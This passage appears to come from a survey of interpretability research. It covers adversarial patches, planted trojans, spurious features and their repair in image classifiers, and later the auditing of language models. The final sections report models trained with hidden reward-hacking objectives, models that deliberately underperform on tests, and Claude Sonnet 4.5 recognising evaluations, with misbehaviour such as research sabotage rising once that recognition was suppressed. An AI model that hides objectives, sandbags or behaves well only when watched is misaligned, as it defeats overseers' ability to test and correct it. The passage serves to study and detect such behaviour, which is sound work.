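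Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, did away with the fixed list of concepts. They asked people to describe about 20,000 neurons in ordinary words, after looking at the 15 images that excited each neuron most. They then trained a captioning program, MILAN, on the answers. For a new neuron, MILAN looks for the description $d$ with the highest value of

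$$\log p(d \mid E) - 0.2\,\log p(d)$$

where $E$ is the set of image regions that excite the neuron. The first term favours descriptions that people would probably give for those regions. The second penalises stock phrases that people might use for almost any neuron. MILAN could also describe neurons in a vision transformer, a newer design, after training only on convolutional networks.

To find a flaw, Hernandez and colleagues looked for neurons whose MILAN descriptions contained words with very different meanings. MILAN described one neuron in an ImageNet classifier as detecting animals and vehicles, and the connection weights linked this neuron to "amphibian", "hermit crab" and "jeep". The researchers chose three photographs without animals or vehicles and pasted an animal or a vehicle into each. The classifier gave wrong answers that they considered completely unrelated to the pasted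 objects.

Three chosen photographs show that such an attack is possible, but not how often it works. The researchers' main example is also weaker than it sounds, because pasting in a military vehicle produced the answer "amphibian", and ImageNet's full name for that class is "amphibian, amphibious vehicle". The answer was therefore close to what they had pasted.

Automated descriptions of neurons can also mislead. The program MILAN described one neuron as detecting "noodle dishes", while a person looking at the same images listed yellow and green animals, food, instruments and other objects. An auditor who trusted MILAN's description would have tested noodles as a patch but not instruments.

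### Starting from the mistake

An auditor who starts with a neuron is limited to the mistakes that neuron causes, so it is often more useful to start with a particular mistake, such as the classifier labeling a bee as a fly, and ask what would cause it. Stephen Casper, Max Nadeau and others did this in 2021 in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*.

They started from the optimized adversarial patch, but their program did not adjust the patch's pixels directly. It adjusted the internal activations of an image generator, a network trained to produce realistic pictures, and used the generator's output as the patch. This favours shapes and textures that people can describe. The program looked for the change $\delta$ to the generator's activations that gives

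$$\arg\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\Big[L\big(C(A(x,\delta,t,l)),\,\hat{y}\big) + R\big(A(x,\delta,t,l)\big)\Big]$$

As in the formula for optimized patches, $A$ is photograph $x$ with a patch pasted in, but the patch now comes from the generator. The loss $L$ is small when the classifier $C$ outputs the target class $\hat{y}$. The term $R$ penalises fine, noisy patterns. Because $x$ comes from photographs of bees, the program learns what to add to a photograph of a bee so that the classifier labels it a fly.

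A person then thought of natural objects that resembled the patches. The patches for bees and flies contained coloured circles, which suggested a traffic light. The classifier labelled one photograph a bee with 55% confidence. After the researchers pasted in a traffic light, it labelled the photograph a fly with 97% confidence.

They tried no more than ten natural pictures for most pairs of classes, so their successes did not come from testing hundreds of objects. But for each object, they show only the six photographs, out of 50, on which it most raised the network's confidence in the target class. And when they tried to make the network classify traffic lights as flies, their natural patches failed, as Casper and colleagues later acknowledged.

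Feature visualization, tested on the same pairs of classes, had suggested no useful patch for the two kinds of elephant. The researchers had generated images to maximise the score of each elephant class. The object that worked as a patch was blue, but the generated African elephants contained no more blue than the Indian ones. For bees and flies, the researchers found only limited signs of anything like a traffic light. They suggest that the method failed because an image generated for "fly" shows what is typical of flies, and bees share much of it.

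This counts against reading generated images of whole classes, but less clearly against the atlas, because the comparison did not include the sorting by attribution used in the atlas's two-class view. The atlas could still miss something that matters only beside a bee, because it calculates attributions in the photographs where the features occur, and most of those are not of bees.

### A program that chooses the picture

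In 2022, Casper and colleagues automated the step that had still required human imagination, using a method called SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings). An embedding here is the activation vector that a picture produces just before the classifier's last layer. For a chosen original class and target class, the program works as follows.

1. It computes 30 patches with the image generator and keeps the ten that fool the classifier best.
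2. It runs these ten patches and about 265,000 natural pictures through the classifier and records their embeddings. (Casper and colleagues give the total as 265,457, but the sizes they list for their collections add up to 245,457.)
3. It measures the cosine similarity between each natural picture's embedding and each computed patch's, and keeps the 300 natural pictures that come closest to any of the patches. It leaves out pictures for which the classifier ranks the target class among its ten likeliest answers.
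4. It pastes each of the 300 pictures at random locations in 50 photographs of the original class and keeps the ten that most increase the classifier's confidence in the target.

Before the third step, the program reduces the influence of neurons whose activations vary across the computed patches. For each neuron, it divides the standard deviation of the activations by their average. The neuron's weight is 1 minus this ratio, or zero if that is negative. For example, if two patches gave three neurons the invented activations $(4, 6, 4)$ and $(4, 2, 0)$, the weights would be 1, about 0.29 and 0. The first neuron counts fully because both patches excite it equally, so it probably has something to do with their success. The program also gives more weight to the patches that fooled the classifier most.

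The embeddings let the program screen only 300 natural pictures for each pair of classes, which takes 15,000 classifications, instead of pasting every natural picture into all 50 photographs, which would take about 13 million. In addition to the screening, computing the 30 patches takes about 61,000 classifications, which are slower because the program also has to calculate how to improve each patch. The natural pictures need to go through the classifier only once to produce their embeddings, which are the same for every pair of classes.

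SNAFUE and the atlas both depend on similarities between activation vectors. The atlas places the vectors on a flat map, which distorts the distances between them, then averages them within cells and shows each average as a blurry icon that someone must interpret. SNAFUE compares the vectors in their original space and shows a person only the final ten photographs, so using it requires access to the network's internals but not an understanding of them.

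### Nine old attacks and 5,000 new pairs

Casper and colleagues tested SNAFUE on the nine successful copy/paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers that they knew of: three from the atlas work, three from Hernandez and colleagues, and three from Casper's own work in 2021. Given the same pairs of classes, SNAFUE found natural patches that worked for all nine. In most cases the patches had features similar to those people had found, and SNAFUE also found new ones.

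The replication used ResNet18 rather than InceptionV1, so snorkellers, whales and frying pans were vulnerable to this kind of attack in more than one classifier. But people had already picked classes that were easy to confuse, so the program did not have to find them. For the attacks of Hernandez and colleagues, it also had to fool the classifier on only one photograph, the original.

The larger search did not depend on earlier discoveries. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the researchers took the five classes the network most often confused with it, which gave 5,000 pairs and 50,000 patches. For 963 of the pairs, or about one in five, the best patch worked on at least half of the photographs. The atlas work gave no comparable total of attempts. However, this result applies only to similar classes, and the earlier comparison with pieces of real photographs of the target class suggests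 that not every success reveals a surprising mistake.

Casper and colleagues attribute some of the successes to biases in the training data, as with noodles and woks. Cats made the classifier mistake envelopes for cartons, and young children made it mistake tandem bicycles for tricycles. Other errors were more like the baseball example, because the network seemed to treat things that look alike as the same. Black and white birds counted towards "killer whale", parallel lines towards "spatula", and red or orange cars towards "fiddler crab". The program found both kinds of flaw but could not tell them apart, so a person had to sort them.

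The results for unrelated classes depend heavily on what counts as success. In the test with clothing and traffic-related objects, only one natural patch in 1,000 worked on half of the photographs, but 54% worked on at least one of the 50. Lowering the threshold that far makes nearly any pair of classes look vulnerable, and a patch that works once in 50 is little evidence of what the network has learned.

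The search method may not be the main reason for the poor results. In the 2021 tests, the researchers pasted photographs of randomly chosen target classes into unrelated photographs, and the classifier's average confidence in the target was only 0.24%. Those patches covered about 6% of the image, while SNAFUE's covered about 15%. But if a picture of the target has so little effect, a picture of something else will seldom do better.

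Casper and colleagues also tried to automate the final interpretation. One program captioned the ten pictures for each attack, and ChatGPT summarised the captions. The summaries correctly identified cats and children, but mentioned birds and cars without saying that the birds were black and white and the cars were red. ChatGPT found no common theme in the pictures with parallel lines. Even a person could not always tell which feature caused a mistake. For a mistake between two dog breeds, several of the ten pictures shared brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds or green grass, any of which might have been responsible.

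### Planting flaws to test the tools

Nobody has a complete list of an ordinary classifier's flaws, so researchers who search one can't tell how many they missed. For their 2023 benchmark, Casper and colleagues addressed this by planting trojans and testing whether interpretability tools could help people find them. They wanted a task with a known answer that still resembled finding an unknown bug, which these tools had seldom been used to do.

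They planted 12 trojans in a ResNet50 classifier by altering a small part of its training data and training it a little longer. For the natural-feature trojans, they only changed the labels of photographs that already contained the trigger, about one photograph in 1,500 for each trojan. The finished network was 2.9 percentage points less accurate on ordinary photographs.

| Type of trojan (four of each) | Trigger | Example | How often the trigger worked |
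|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture pasted into the image | A strawberry turns "red wolf" into "goose" | 92–98% |
| Style | A texture applied to the whole image | Jaguar markings produce "vizsla", a dog breed | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | An object already in the photograph | A fork produces "cicada" | 31–43% |

Casper and colleagues first tested 16 feature-attribution tools, which make heat maps. They made the task easy by supplying images that contained the patch triggers, then measured how well each tool's map matched the trigger's true position. For comparison, they used a simple edge-marking program that does not use the classifier. Most of the tools struggled to beat it. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records how the classifier's answer changes, consistently beat it.

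They then tested seven existing tools that generate images from the network without needing examples of the trigger, and two new ones, SNAFUE and a variant of the 2021 method. Each tool had its own group of 100 people, who saw ten of its images for each trojan and chose the trigger from eight options. A tenth group of 100 saw the images from all nine tools. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

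| Tool | How it makes its images | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TABOR | Reconstructs a possible trojan trigger | Among the worst |
| Feature visualization, built from wave patterns (two versions) | Excites either inner neurons or the target class's output | Both among the worst |
| Feature visualization of inner neurons, drawn by a small network | Excites neurons that support the target class | In between |
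| Feature visualization of the target class, drawn by a small network | Excites the target class's output | Among the best |
| Optimized adversarial patch | Adjusts pixels to force the target class | In between |
| 2021 method with an image generator | Adjusts the generator's activations | Among the best |
| New variant of the 2021 method | Retrains the generator to produce many patches | Among the best |
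| SNAFUE | Selects natural pictures | Among the best |
| All nine together | Shows participants every tool's images | Best, but not by a statistically significant margin |

No single tool enabled people to identify the trojans more than half the time. Even a score of 50% would overstate what people recognised, because some correct answers would be guesses. If participants either recognised the trigger or picked one of the eight options at random, the share $k$ who recognised it would satisfy

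$$0.5 = k + \frac{1-k}{8}$$

which gives about 43%. Casper and colleagues found that multiple choice could flatter a tool in another way too. TABOR's images of the style trojans looked essentially like random noise, but the noise may have happened to resemble the correct option more than the others.

The poor results for inner neurons are the most relevant to the atlas. Casper and colleagues suggest that they arise because a network usually recognises a trigger through a pattern across many neurons, and because pictures of individual neurons include many distracting features that have little to do with the trojan. The atlas was designed to deal with the first problem by showing combinations of neurons. It would probably make the second one worse, since most of its hundreds or thousands of icons would have nothing to do with the trojan.

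No tool successfully helped people find the style trojans. SNAFUE's failure is easy to understand, because it searches for a picture to paste into a photograph, while a style trojan responds to a change in the texture of the whole image. But tools that generate images from scratch also failed.

The researchers also announced a competition based on the benchmark and recommended that auditors combine several tools rather than look for a single best one. To make such tests cheaper, they tried replacing the human participants with CLIP, the image-and-text model, but people gave better and more consistent answers.

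### How much a clean result is worth

The fourth condition asks for a search that finds most flaws of its kind. Suppose a network has a flaw with probability $p$, and a search finds the flaw with probability $d$ and never raises a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the network has the flaw anyway is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

If $p$ is 50%, a search that finds 95% of flaws would reduce this probability to about 5%. A search that finds 43% would reduce it only to 36%, and one that finds none, as with the style trojans, would leave it at 50%.

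The benchmark's 43% is only a rough guide to $d$. The participants were members of the public who each gave one answer. A team of specialists could discuss the images and test their guesses on the network, and might score much higher. But most conditions made the task easier than a real audit. The tools already had the class that the trojan produced, and participants knew that one of eight options was correct. Casper and colleagues add that planting a trojan tends to create an especially strong association, so real flaws may be harder to find.

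SNAFUE may also miss flaws that are well within its scope. In one version of the experiment, the researchers added the exact triggers of the four patch trojans to the collection of natural pictures, so the program only had to pick them out. Although the triggers worked on more than 90% of photographs, SNAFUE ranked the right one among its ten best pictures for only two of the four trojans.

SNAFUE found better natural patches when it screened more pictures, but its results were similar whether it computed four patches at the start, 64, or any number in between. This is probably because the patches kept exploiting the same weaknesses. Casper and colleagues warned in 2022 that this redundancy could leave other weaknesses between the same two classes undiscovered.

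## Can such flaws be found across all classes and repaired?

Rohin Shah took the hand-made patches as a clear sign that researchers were learning something real about the network. In the Alignment Newsletter in 2019, he wrote that the next step would be to use interpretability to "actually fix the network". He said this would also require ways to "tweak" networks, which interpretability research did not normally cover. Carter and colleagues did not repair InceptionV1, a research model that was about five years old by then. Later groups searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for spurious features and tried to remove the network's reliance on them.

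### Five neurons for each class

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, searched a list of neurons instead of a map. They used a version of the network ResNet-50 that had learned from images altered to fool it. In such a network, the neurons in the last layer before the logits often respond to things people can recognise. There are 2,048 of these neurons, so Singla and Feizi scored each neuron $j$ for each class $i$ and kept the top five per class:

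$$\text{importance}_{i,j} = \bar{r}_j(i)\, w_{i,j}$$

Here $\bar{r}_j(i)$ is the neuron's average activation over the photographs that the network assigns to the class, and $w_{i,j}$ is the weight connecting the neuron to the class's logit. Earlier researchers had looked for neurons linked to wrong answers. That approach fails when a network uses a spurious feature to classify every photograph correctly, because there are no errors to examine.

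Five crowd workers then judged whether each neuron responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. They saw the five photographs from the class that activated the neuron most, along with heat maps and copies altered to activate it further. Singla and Feizi called the neuron's feature "core" if most workers chose the main object, and "spurious" if most chose either of the other answers. Across 232 classes, workers judged 160 of the 1,160 features spurious, and these came from 93 classes. For "miniskirt", "space bar" and "seatbelt", all five features were spurious.

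To test whether ordinary classifiers depended on these features, Singla and Feizi used the heat maps to add noise to one region of a photograph at a time. A standard ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of its "drake" photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell by at least 41.5 percentage points when the noise was on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, but by at most 4.6 points when it was on a core region, such as the bird's head. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core region.

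In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) extended the labels to all 1,000 classes. They counted 630 spurious features out of 5,000, in 357 classes. One feature, probably mountains, was spurious for "alpine ibex", "ski" and "marmot" but core for "valley" and "volcano". Carter's class atlas for "ibex" had shown rocky hillsides, which suggested the same association.

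In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) used these labels to test classifiers without adding noise. They ranked the photographs in each class by how strongly each one activated the class's spurious neurons. Otters in rippling water, for example, ranked high, and otters on land ranked low. All 89 classifiers they tested were roughly 10 to 30 percentage points less accurate on the ten lowest-ranked photographs per class than on the ten highest. This gap varied much more between classes than between classifiers, which suggests that the training photographs matter more than the design of the network.

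Wang and colleagues also found a flaw that they believe nobody had reported. They kept the neurons from the ImageNet network and trained only a new last layer to tell blond from brown hair in celebrity portraits. Some of the neurons this classifier relied on responded to faces, and the photographs that activated them most suggested that it linked brown skin with brown hair, so it would probably misclassify blond people with brown skin. This is close to the kind of bias that OpenAI hoped atlases would expose.

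### Splitting a class's evidence into components

In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues looked for a more serious fault, which they call a harmful spurious feature: one that can produce the class's label by itself, when the object is absent. A classifier that becomes more confident about a hummingbird because there is a feeder beside it may only be using context, but it is wrong if it labels a feeder with no bird "hummingbird".

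They also started with a ResNet-50 trained to resist altered images, but they examined combinations of neurons. As in InceptionV1, a class's logit is a weighted sum of the last layer's activations plus a constant. Neuhaus and colleagues kept each neuron's weighted activation separate for every training photograph of the class. They then used principal component analysis to find the combinations that varied most between those photographs. This lets them write the logit of class $k$ for photograph $x$ as

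$$f_k(x) = c_k + \sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x)$$

The constant $c_k$ is the average logit for the class's own training photographs. Each $\alpha_l^{(k)}(x)$ is how much component $l$ adds to or subtracts from that average. Feeders are visible in about 15% of the hummingbird photographs, so their presence is one of the main ways the photographs differ, and one component captures it.

For each of the 128 components that varied most, a program changed a plain grey image to increase that component's contribution. The researchers kept the ten components whose generated images the classifier assigned to the class most confidently. A machine-learning researcher then looked at each generated image, the five training photographs with the highest values for the component, and heat maps of all six. The researcher marked the component as spurious if the images and heat maps consistently showed or highlighted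 something other than the class's object. This review took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained, in 233 classes.

### A feeder without a hummingbird

To confirm that these features were harmful, Neuhaus and colleagues searched nine million photographs from another collection for ones that strongly activated a spurious component. For each of 100 classes, they chose 75 photographs in which two people agreed that the spurious feature was present and the class's object was not. The classifiers' mistakes included labelling bees on a feeder "hummingbird", graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves "koala". All 75 photographs for "puck" received that label, apparently because of the ice hockey players. A strong recent classifier labelled 71% or 76% of the handwriting pages "quill" (the paper gives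 both figures).

The researchers kept a photograph of a hockey player or handwriting only if at least two of four classifiers had already given it the wrong label, so these rates don't apply to ordinary photographs of those subjects. They also collected a small but fairer sample of ten photographs each of feeders, canal-side buildings and American flags, without using any classifier to select them. The ResNet-50 got 21 of these 30 wrong, labelling six of the feeders "hummingbird", eight of the buildings "gondola" and seven of the flags "flagpole".

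Salient ImageNet lists no spurious feature for 46 of the 100 classes, including "hummingbird", "koala" and "freight car". One reason is that the five most important neurons for a class often respond to much the same thing. For "badger", three of the five had the same top photographs. For "groom", four neurons had very similar photographs, yet workers labelled three of them spurious and one core by majority vote. Principal components have to point in different directions, so ten of them are less likely to repeat one feature.

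The comparison favours the newer method, because Neuhaus and colleagues chose the 100 classes from those in which it had found something. Salient ImageNet has more spurious features in total, partly because it includes features that cannot produce the label by themselves. Still, if neuron labelling reported something in only 54 of these 100 classes, it found at most 54% of these harmful features. At that detection rate, a search that finds nothing would lower the probability of a flaw from 50% to only about 32%, according to the formula in the previous section.

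### Taking the evidence away

Once a person has labelled a component as spurious, SpuFix, the method in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, sets the component's contribution to zero whenever it is positive and leaves negative contributions unchanged. It requires no retraining. The invented examples below use a constant of 5 and two components, one for the bird and one for the feeder.

| Photograph | Bird | Feeder | "Hummingbird" logit before | After | Highest logit of another class |
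|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird at a feeder | 4 | 3 | 12 | 9 | 2 |
| Hummingbird, no feeder | 4 | −1 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Bee on a feeder | −2 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 7 ("bee") |
| Hummingbird mostly hidden by a feeder | −1 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 5 |

The repair corrects the classifier's answer for the bee but makes its answer for the hidden hummingbird wrong. Neuhaus and colleagues saw the same effect in practice. Several of the new errors were on test photographs in which the object was barely visible or missing, and which the classifier had labelled correctly only because of the spurious feature. They argue that losing these right answers is a good sign.

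Neuhaus and colleagues measured the benefit of the repair by comparing the 75 photographs for each class, which show only the spurious feature, with photographs of the class itself. The score, called AUC, is the chance that a photograph of the class gets a higher probability for that class than a photograph showing only the spurious feature. A perfect classifier would score 1, and guessing would score 0.5. They also transferred the repair to other networks by finding the direction in each network that best matched each spurious component.

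| Classifier | Mean AUC before | After | ImageNet accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 used for the search | 0.630 | 0.763 | 57.4% | 56.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.819 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| VOLO-D5 | 0.882 | 0.907 | 87.1% | 87.1% |
| EVA-Giant, trained on far more images | 0.919 | 0.925 | 89.8% | 89.8% |

The gain is large for the network the researchers had searched and small for the stronger ones. A classifier with an AUC above 0.9 can still have a serious fault. The one that labelled most of the handwriting "quill" scored 0.93 for that class. On the 30 photographs the researchers had collected without a classifier, the repair reduced the ResNet-50's errors from 21 to seven.

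More varied training data sometimes helped more than the repair. The network ViT-B had a mean AUC of 0.850 when trained only on the 1,000 classes. A version first trained on a larger ImageNet, which has separate classes for flags and bird feeders, reached 0.917.

Wang and colleagues repaired classifiers by retraining the last layer on the 100 photographs in each affected class that ranked lowest for spurious features. This took minutes on one processor. It reduced the gap in accuracy between high-ranked and low-ranked photographs by 10 to 20 points, to below 5, and lowered overall accuracy by one to three points. Retraining on 100 random photographs per class did not close the gap, so the choice of photographs mattered. Part of the reduction came from lower accuracy on high-ranked photographs, such as those of otters in water, where these classifiers did worse than the ones retrained on random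 photographs.

A more thorough repair is to train the whole network differently. Singla and colleagues added noise to everything outside the core regions during training and penalised the network for being sensitive to those areas. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy rose by 12 points on photographs with noise outside the core regions and by 0.58 points on clean ones. But the test used the same kind of noise as the training, so some of the gain may come from the network learning to cope with noise.

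### Rewriting one rule

All of these repairs change how the network weighs a feature for particular classes. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, instead changed how the network represents a feature, which affects every class. One aim was to make an ImageNet classifier recognise vehicles on snowy roads. They took a photograph of a police van and replaced the road with a snow texture. At a chosen layer, they recorded the input vectors at the snowy positions and the output vectors at the same positions in the original photograph. They then adjusted the layer's weights so that the inputs for snow would produce the outputs for road.

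To limit side effects, they allowed only a change of the form

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}d)^{\top}$$

where $W$ is the layer's old weights, $d$ is the main direction of the snow vectors, and $C$ records how the layer's inputs usually vary. The program chooses $\Lambda$ to bring the outputs as close to "road" as it can. For a linear layer, an input $k$ now produces $Wk + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}d \cdot k)$. An input at right angles to $C^{-1}d$ therefore gives the same output as before, and the use of $C$ steers the change away from directions that ordinary inputs often take.

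This single artificial example reduced errors on real photographs of several kinds of vehicle in snow. The main risk was to classes such as "ski", where snow is expected. On 246 ImageNet test photographs containing snow, accuracy fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, or three fewer photographs classified correctly.

Santurkar and colleagues also edited a version of CLIP, which labelled household objects "iPod" if someone attached a piece of paper with that word on it. Again using one example, they changed the network so that it treated the written word as a blank area, which corrected all the errors in their test. Ordinary retraining on the same example fixed many of the errors but tended to cause new ones.

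In a larger test with artificially altered photographs, the edit used three examples from one class, such as cars with wooden wheels. It often removed more than 20% of the errors that the same alteration caused in other classes. Retraining usually caused more errors in those classes than it fixed.

Editing comes closest to the tweaking that Shah had in mind, but Santurkar and colleagues assume that the designer already knows about the flaw. To look for flaws, they used a program that changed the appearance of one thing, such as the grass, in many photographs and measured how far accuracy fell, without examining the network's internals. Accuracy fell by 25% for croquet balls and hardly at all for collies.

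### What people still have to decide

Labelling all of ImageNet's neurons took 25,000 judgements, with five workers per feature. Neuhaus and colleagues reduced the initial search to 13 hours of one person's time, plus the second check. In January 2025, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues presented a method that they describe as working without human input (*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*).

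SemanticLens collects the photographs that activate each neuron most and crops them to the part the neuron responds to. It passes the crops through a model such as CLIP, which represents images and text as vectors in the same space, and averages the results into one vector per neuron. A program can then compare each neuron's vector with the vector for a phrase. An auditor can search for neurons that detect a concept such as "water", or have the program label all the neurons. Given a list of valid concepts and a list of spurious ones, the program sorts the neurons into valid, spurious and unexpected. The last group is meant to catch what a test of named concepts would miss, such as the hospital tags in the experiments by Adebayo and colleagues. Dreyer and colleagues report using the method to check a melanoma classifier against a rule that doctors use to assess moles, and to trace spurious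 correlations back to the training data.

Someone still has to write the two lists and decide what to do about the unexpected neurons. The labels also depend on CLIP, which mistook a teapot with a note on it for an iPod and could therefore mislabel a neuron whose photographs contain writing.

A feature that people label as spurious can still be useful. Singla and colleagues classed the flame as spurious for "matchstick", but a flame is good evidence of a match when its glare hides the stick, and they did not want training to discard that evidence. Wang and colleagues say that their method could also work without a person, but they prefer to let people decide which features a classifier should ignore.

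### Noodles, but not baseballs

The repairs in these papers mostly deal with spurious correlations, such as the link between noodles and woks. The labelling methods would probably have missed the baseball, because they showed people only photographs from the class in question. For "great white shark", a detector of stitching and teeth would have appeared as five sharks with open mouths, and people would have correctly labelled it core. Neuhaus and colleagues also sorted nine million photographs, which might have brought baseballs to the top, but they did this only for components that someone had already labelled as spurious.

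Wang and colleagues found that 63.8% of the spurious features were core for some other class. Many of these features detect only one thing. A detector of car bodies, for example, is spurious for the class "car wheel" but core for a type of car. But Neuhaus and colleagues noted that some neurons counted as core for one class and spurious for another even though the photographs for the two classes looked quite different. They pointed out that the network has only 2,048 neurons in that layer for 1,000 classes.

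Cutting the link between a car-body detector and "car wheel" removes only bad evidence, but cutting the link between the baseball detector and "great white shark" would also remove good evidence, because the detector responds to the shark's teeth as well. A proper repair would have to separate baseball stitching from teeth. The "iPod" edit is the nearest example, because it stopped CLIP from treating a written word like the object it names while leaving the object's class in place. The same technique might work on a baseball if some earlier layer still represents stitching and teeth differently, but Santurkar and colleagues did not test it on a detector of that kind.

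## Has looking inside a model since caught flaws before release?

The searches for spurious features mostly used image classifiers that had already been released. The fifth condition requires a developer to find a flaw in its own model while it can still repair or discard the model. Most of the evidence on whether this happens comes from language models, the networks behind chatbots, because some of their developers publish what they checked before a release.

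In 2019, Olah's team was using an auditing game to test whether looking inside a network can expose its flaws. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* gives an example in which one researcher secretly modifies a network so that it classifies any image containing both dogs and cats as a rifle. The other has to work out exactly what changed, using only interpretability tools. They can't look at images the network gets wrong, because one photograph of a dog beside a cat would give the answer away. Olah hoped that tools that let researchers win such games reliably would also help them catch flaws that nobody had planted.

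Whether an atlas would help depends on how the modification works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dog in a photograph adds 10 points to "dog", a cat adds 10 to "cat", and each adds 6 to "rifle". The model still labels a photograph of a dog alone "dog", by 10 points to 6, but it labels a photograph of both animals "rifle", by 12 to 10. The atlas for "rifle" would then contain the faces of dogs and cats, which a reader would almost certainly notice. If the modification instead works through a neuron that fires only when both animals are present, the atlas would not reveal it unless its sample included photographs of both together.

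Hubinger's post gives no results from these games, and the OpenAI team does not seem to have published any.

### A hidden objective and four teams

Olah later left OpenAI to help found the AI company Anthropic, where researchers played the game with language models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model an objective and trained it to resist attempts to make it admit to that objective. According to *AuditBench*, the objective was reward hacking, which means pursuing a high score in training instead of doing what the score is meant to measure. Four teams who had not been told the objective tried to find it, and three succeeded.

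In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described an exercise of this kind in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wrote that multiple teams found the planted problem and that some of them used interpretability tools productively. He presented the exercise mainly as practice and said that Anthropic still needed to scale the methods.

Three wins out of four is a good result, but it doesn't measure what looking inside the model contributed, because the 2019 rule allowing only interpretability tools no longer applied. Marks and colleagues introduced a way to expose a hidden objective without looking inside the model. A chatbot normally writes the assistant's side of a conversation. If researchers make it write the user's next message, it may reveal things it learned to conceal only when writing as the assistant.

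A team can play each game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, also from Anthropic, avoids this by giving the same game to AI agents, which can start afresh as often as needed. The agents could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one example, an agent's reading of a model's internals suggested that the model recommended bottled water too often. The agent then confirmed this by questioning the model, much as Carter's team had pasted in a baseball to check what they had read from the map.

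A single agent solved Marks and colleagues' game 13% of the time, often failing because it fixed on an early guess. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. By the formula used earlier for planted trojans, if a search that detects 13% of flaws found nothing, the probability of a flaw would fall only from 50% to about 47%. With a 42% detection rate, it would fall to about 37%.

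Interpretability tools and searches of the training data were both key to winning. This supports looking inside a model, but also searching its training data, which would have been enough to find the noodles. The researchers caution that they had developed their agents on the same game, which may have inflated the results, and that planted behaviours may not resemble natural ones.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a harder game, in which auditors had to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. According to *AuditBench*, the game showed that access to the models' inputs and outputs was not enough. Techniques that read the models' activations looked promising, but the researchers tried them only after the game, when they knew which models were underperforming. They do not regard this as strong evidence that the auditors would have won with these techniques.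 They also could not estimate a detection rate from ten models and one team of auditors.

### The aim of a brain scan

In the same essay, Amodei hoped that a developer would eventually be able to give a finished model a "brain scan" that would be highly likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that let users get around its safeguards. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, which is close to the fourth condition. The date was ambitious, since Amodei himself bet strongly that interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems within five to ten years.

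The main tool that Anthropic uses for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to write each activation vector as a sum of a few parts:

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $h$ is the activation vector, each $d_i$ is a fixed direction representing one feature, and $f_i$ measures how strongly that feature is present. For any one vector, nearly all the $f_i$ are zero. A sparse autoencoder splits up each vector separately, so a rare feature can have its own direction, whereas an atlas averages vectors together and can lose it.

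A model has far more features than anyone can inspect. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but that even a small model may contain a billion or more. If so, the researchers had found about 3% at most. Another AI system labels the features so that no person has to read them all, but an auditor then has to rely on those labels.

### A model that can recognise a test

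A language model's input may reveal that it is being tested, which makes good behaviour in the test weaker evidence of good behaviour in use. InceptionV1 doesn't have this problem, because it gives a photograph the same logits regardless of who supplies it or why. Looking inside could therefore be more valuable for a language model than it was for an image classifier, since an auditor can't resolve the doubt by running more tests of the same kind.

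Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The Transformer article *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that the model told evaluators it was being tested or refused to answer about 13% of the time, much more often than earlier models. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, published with the model, describes invented scenarios that give a model a chance to misbehave, such as by deleting evidence against itself. Sonnet 4.5 did not misbehave in any of these scenarios, but in over 80% of them it wrote that it might be in a test.

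Anthropic's researchers then tried to suppress the internal signs that the model recognised a test. For one set of experiments, they recorded activations for a sentence describing a test and for one describing an ordinary conversation, and took the difference between the two vectors. They also used features from sparse autoencoders with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". While the model ran, they subtracted the chosen vector $v$ at every position in the text:

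$$h' = h - \alpha v$$

If $\alpha$ is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the model writes nonsense. The researchers adjusted it by trial and error.

| Test | Model mentions a test | Misbehaviour normally | Misbehaviour with signs of a test suppressed | Claude Sonnet 4, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented scenarios (100) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector | About 11% |
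| Sabotage of research (50) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

Subtracting a large vector might damage any model enough to make it misbehave, so the researchers repeated the first test with ten randomly chosen features of the same size. The model did not misbehave. This control is better than the random noise used for the hand-made patches, because a random feature is still something the model represents. The researchers could not rule out that some of their vectors also carried information about good and bad conduct. Still, they concluded that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests, though even at its worst it misbehaved less than its predecessor.

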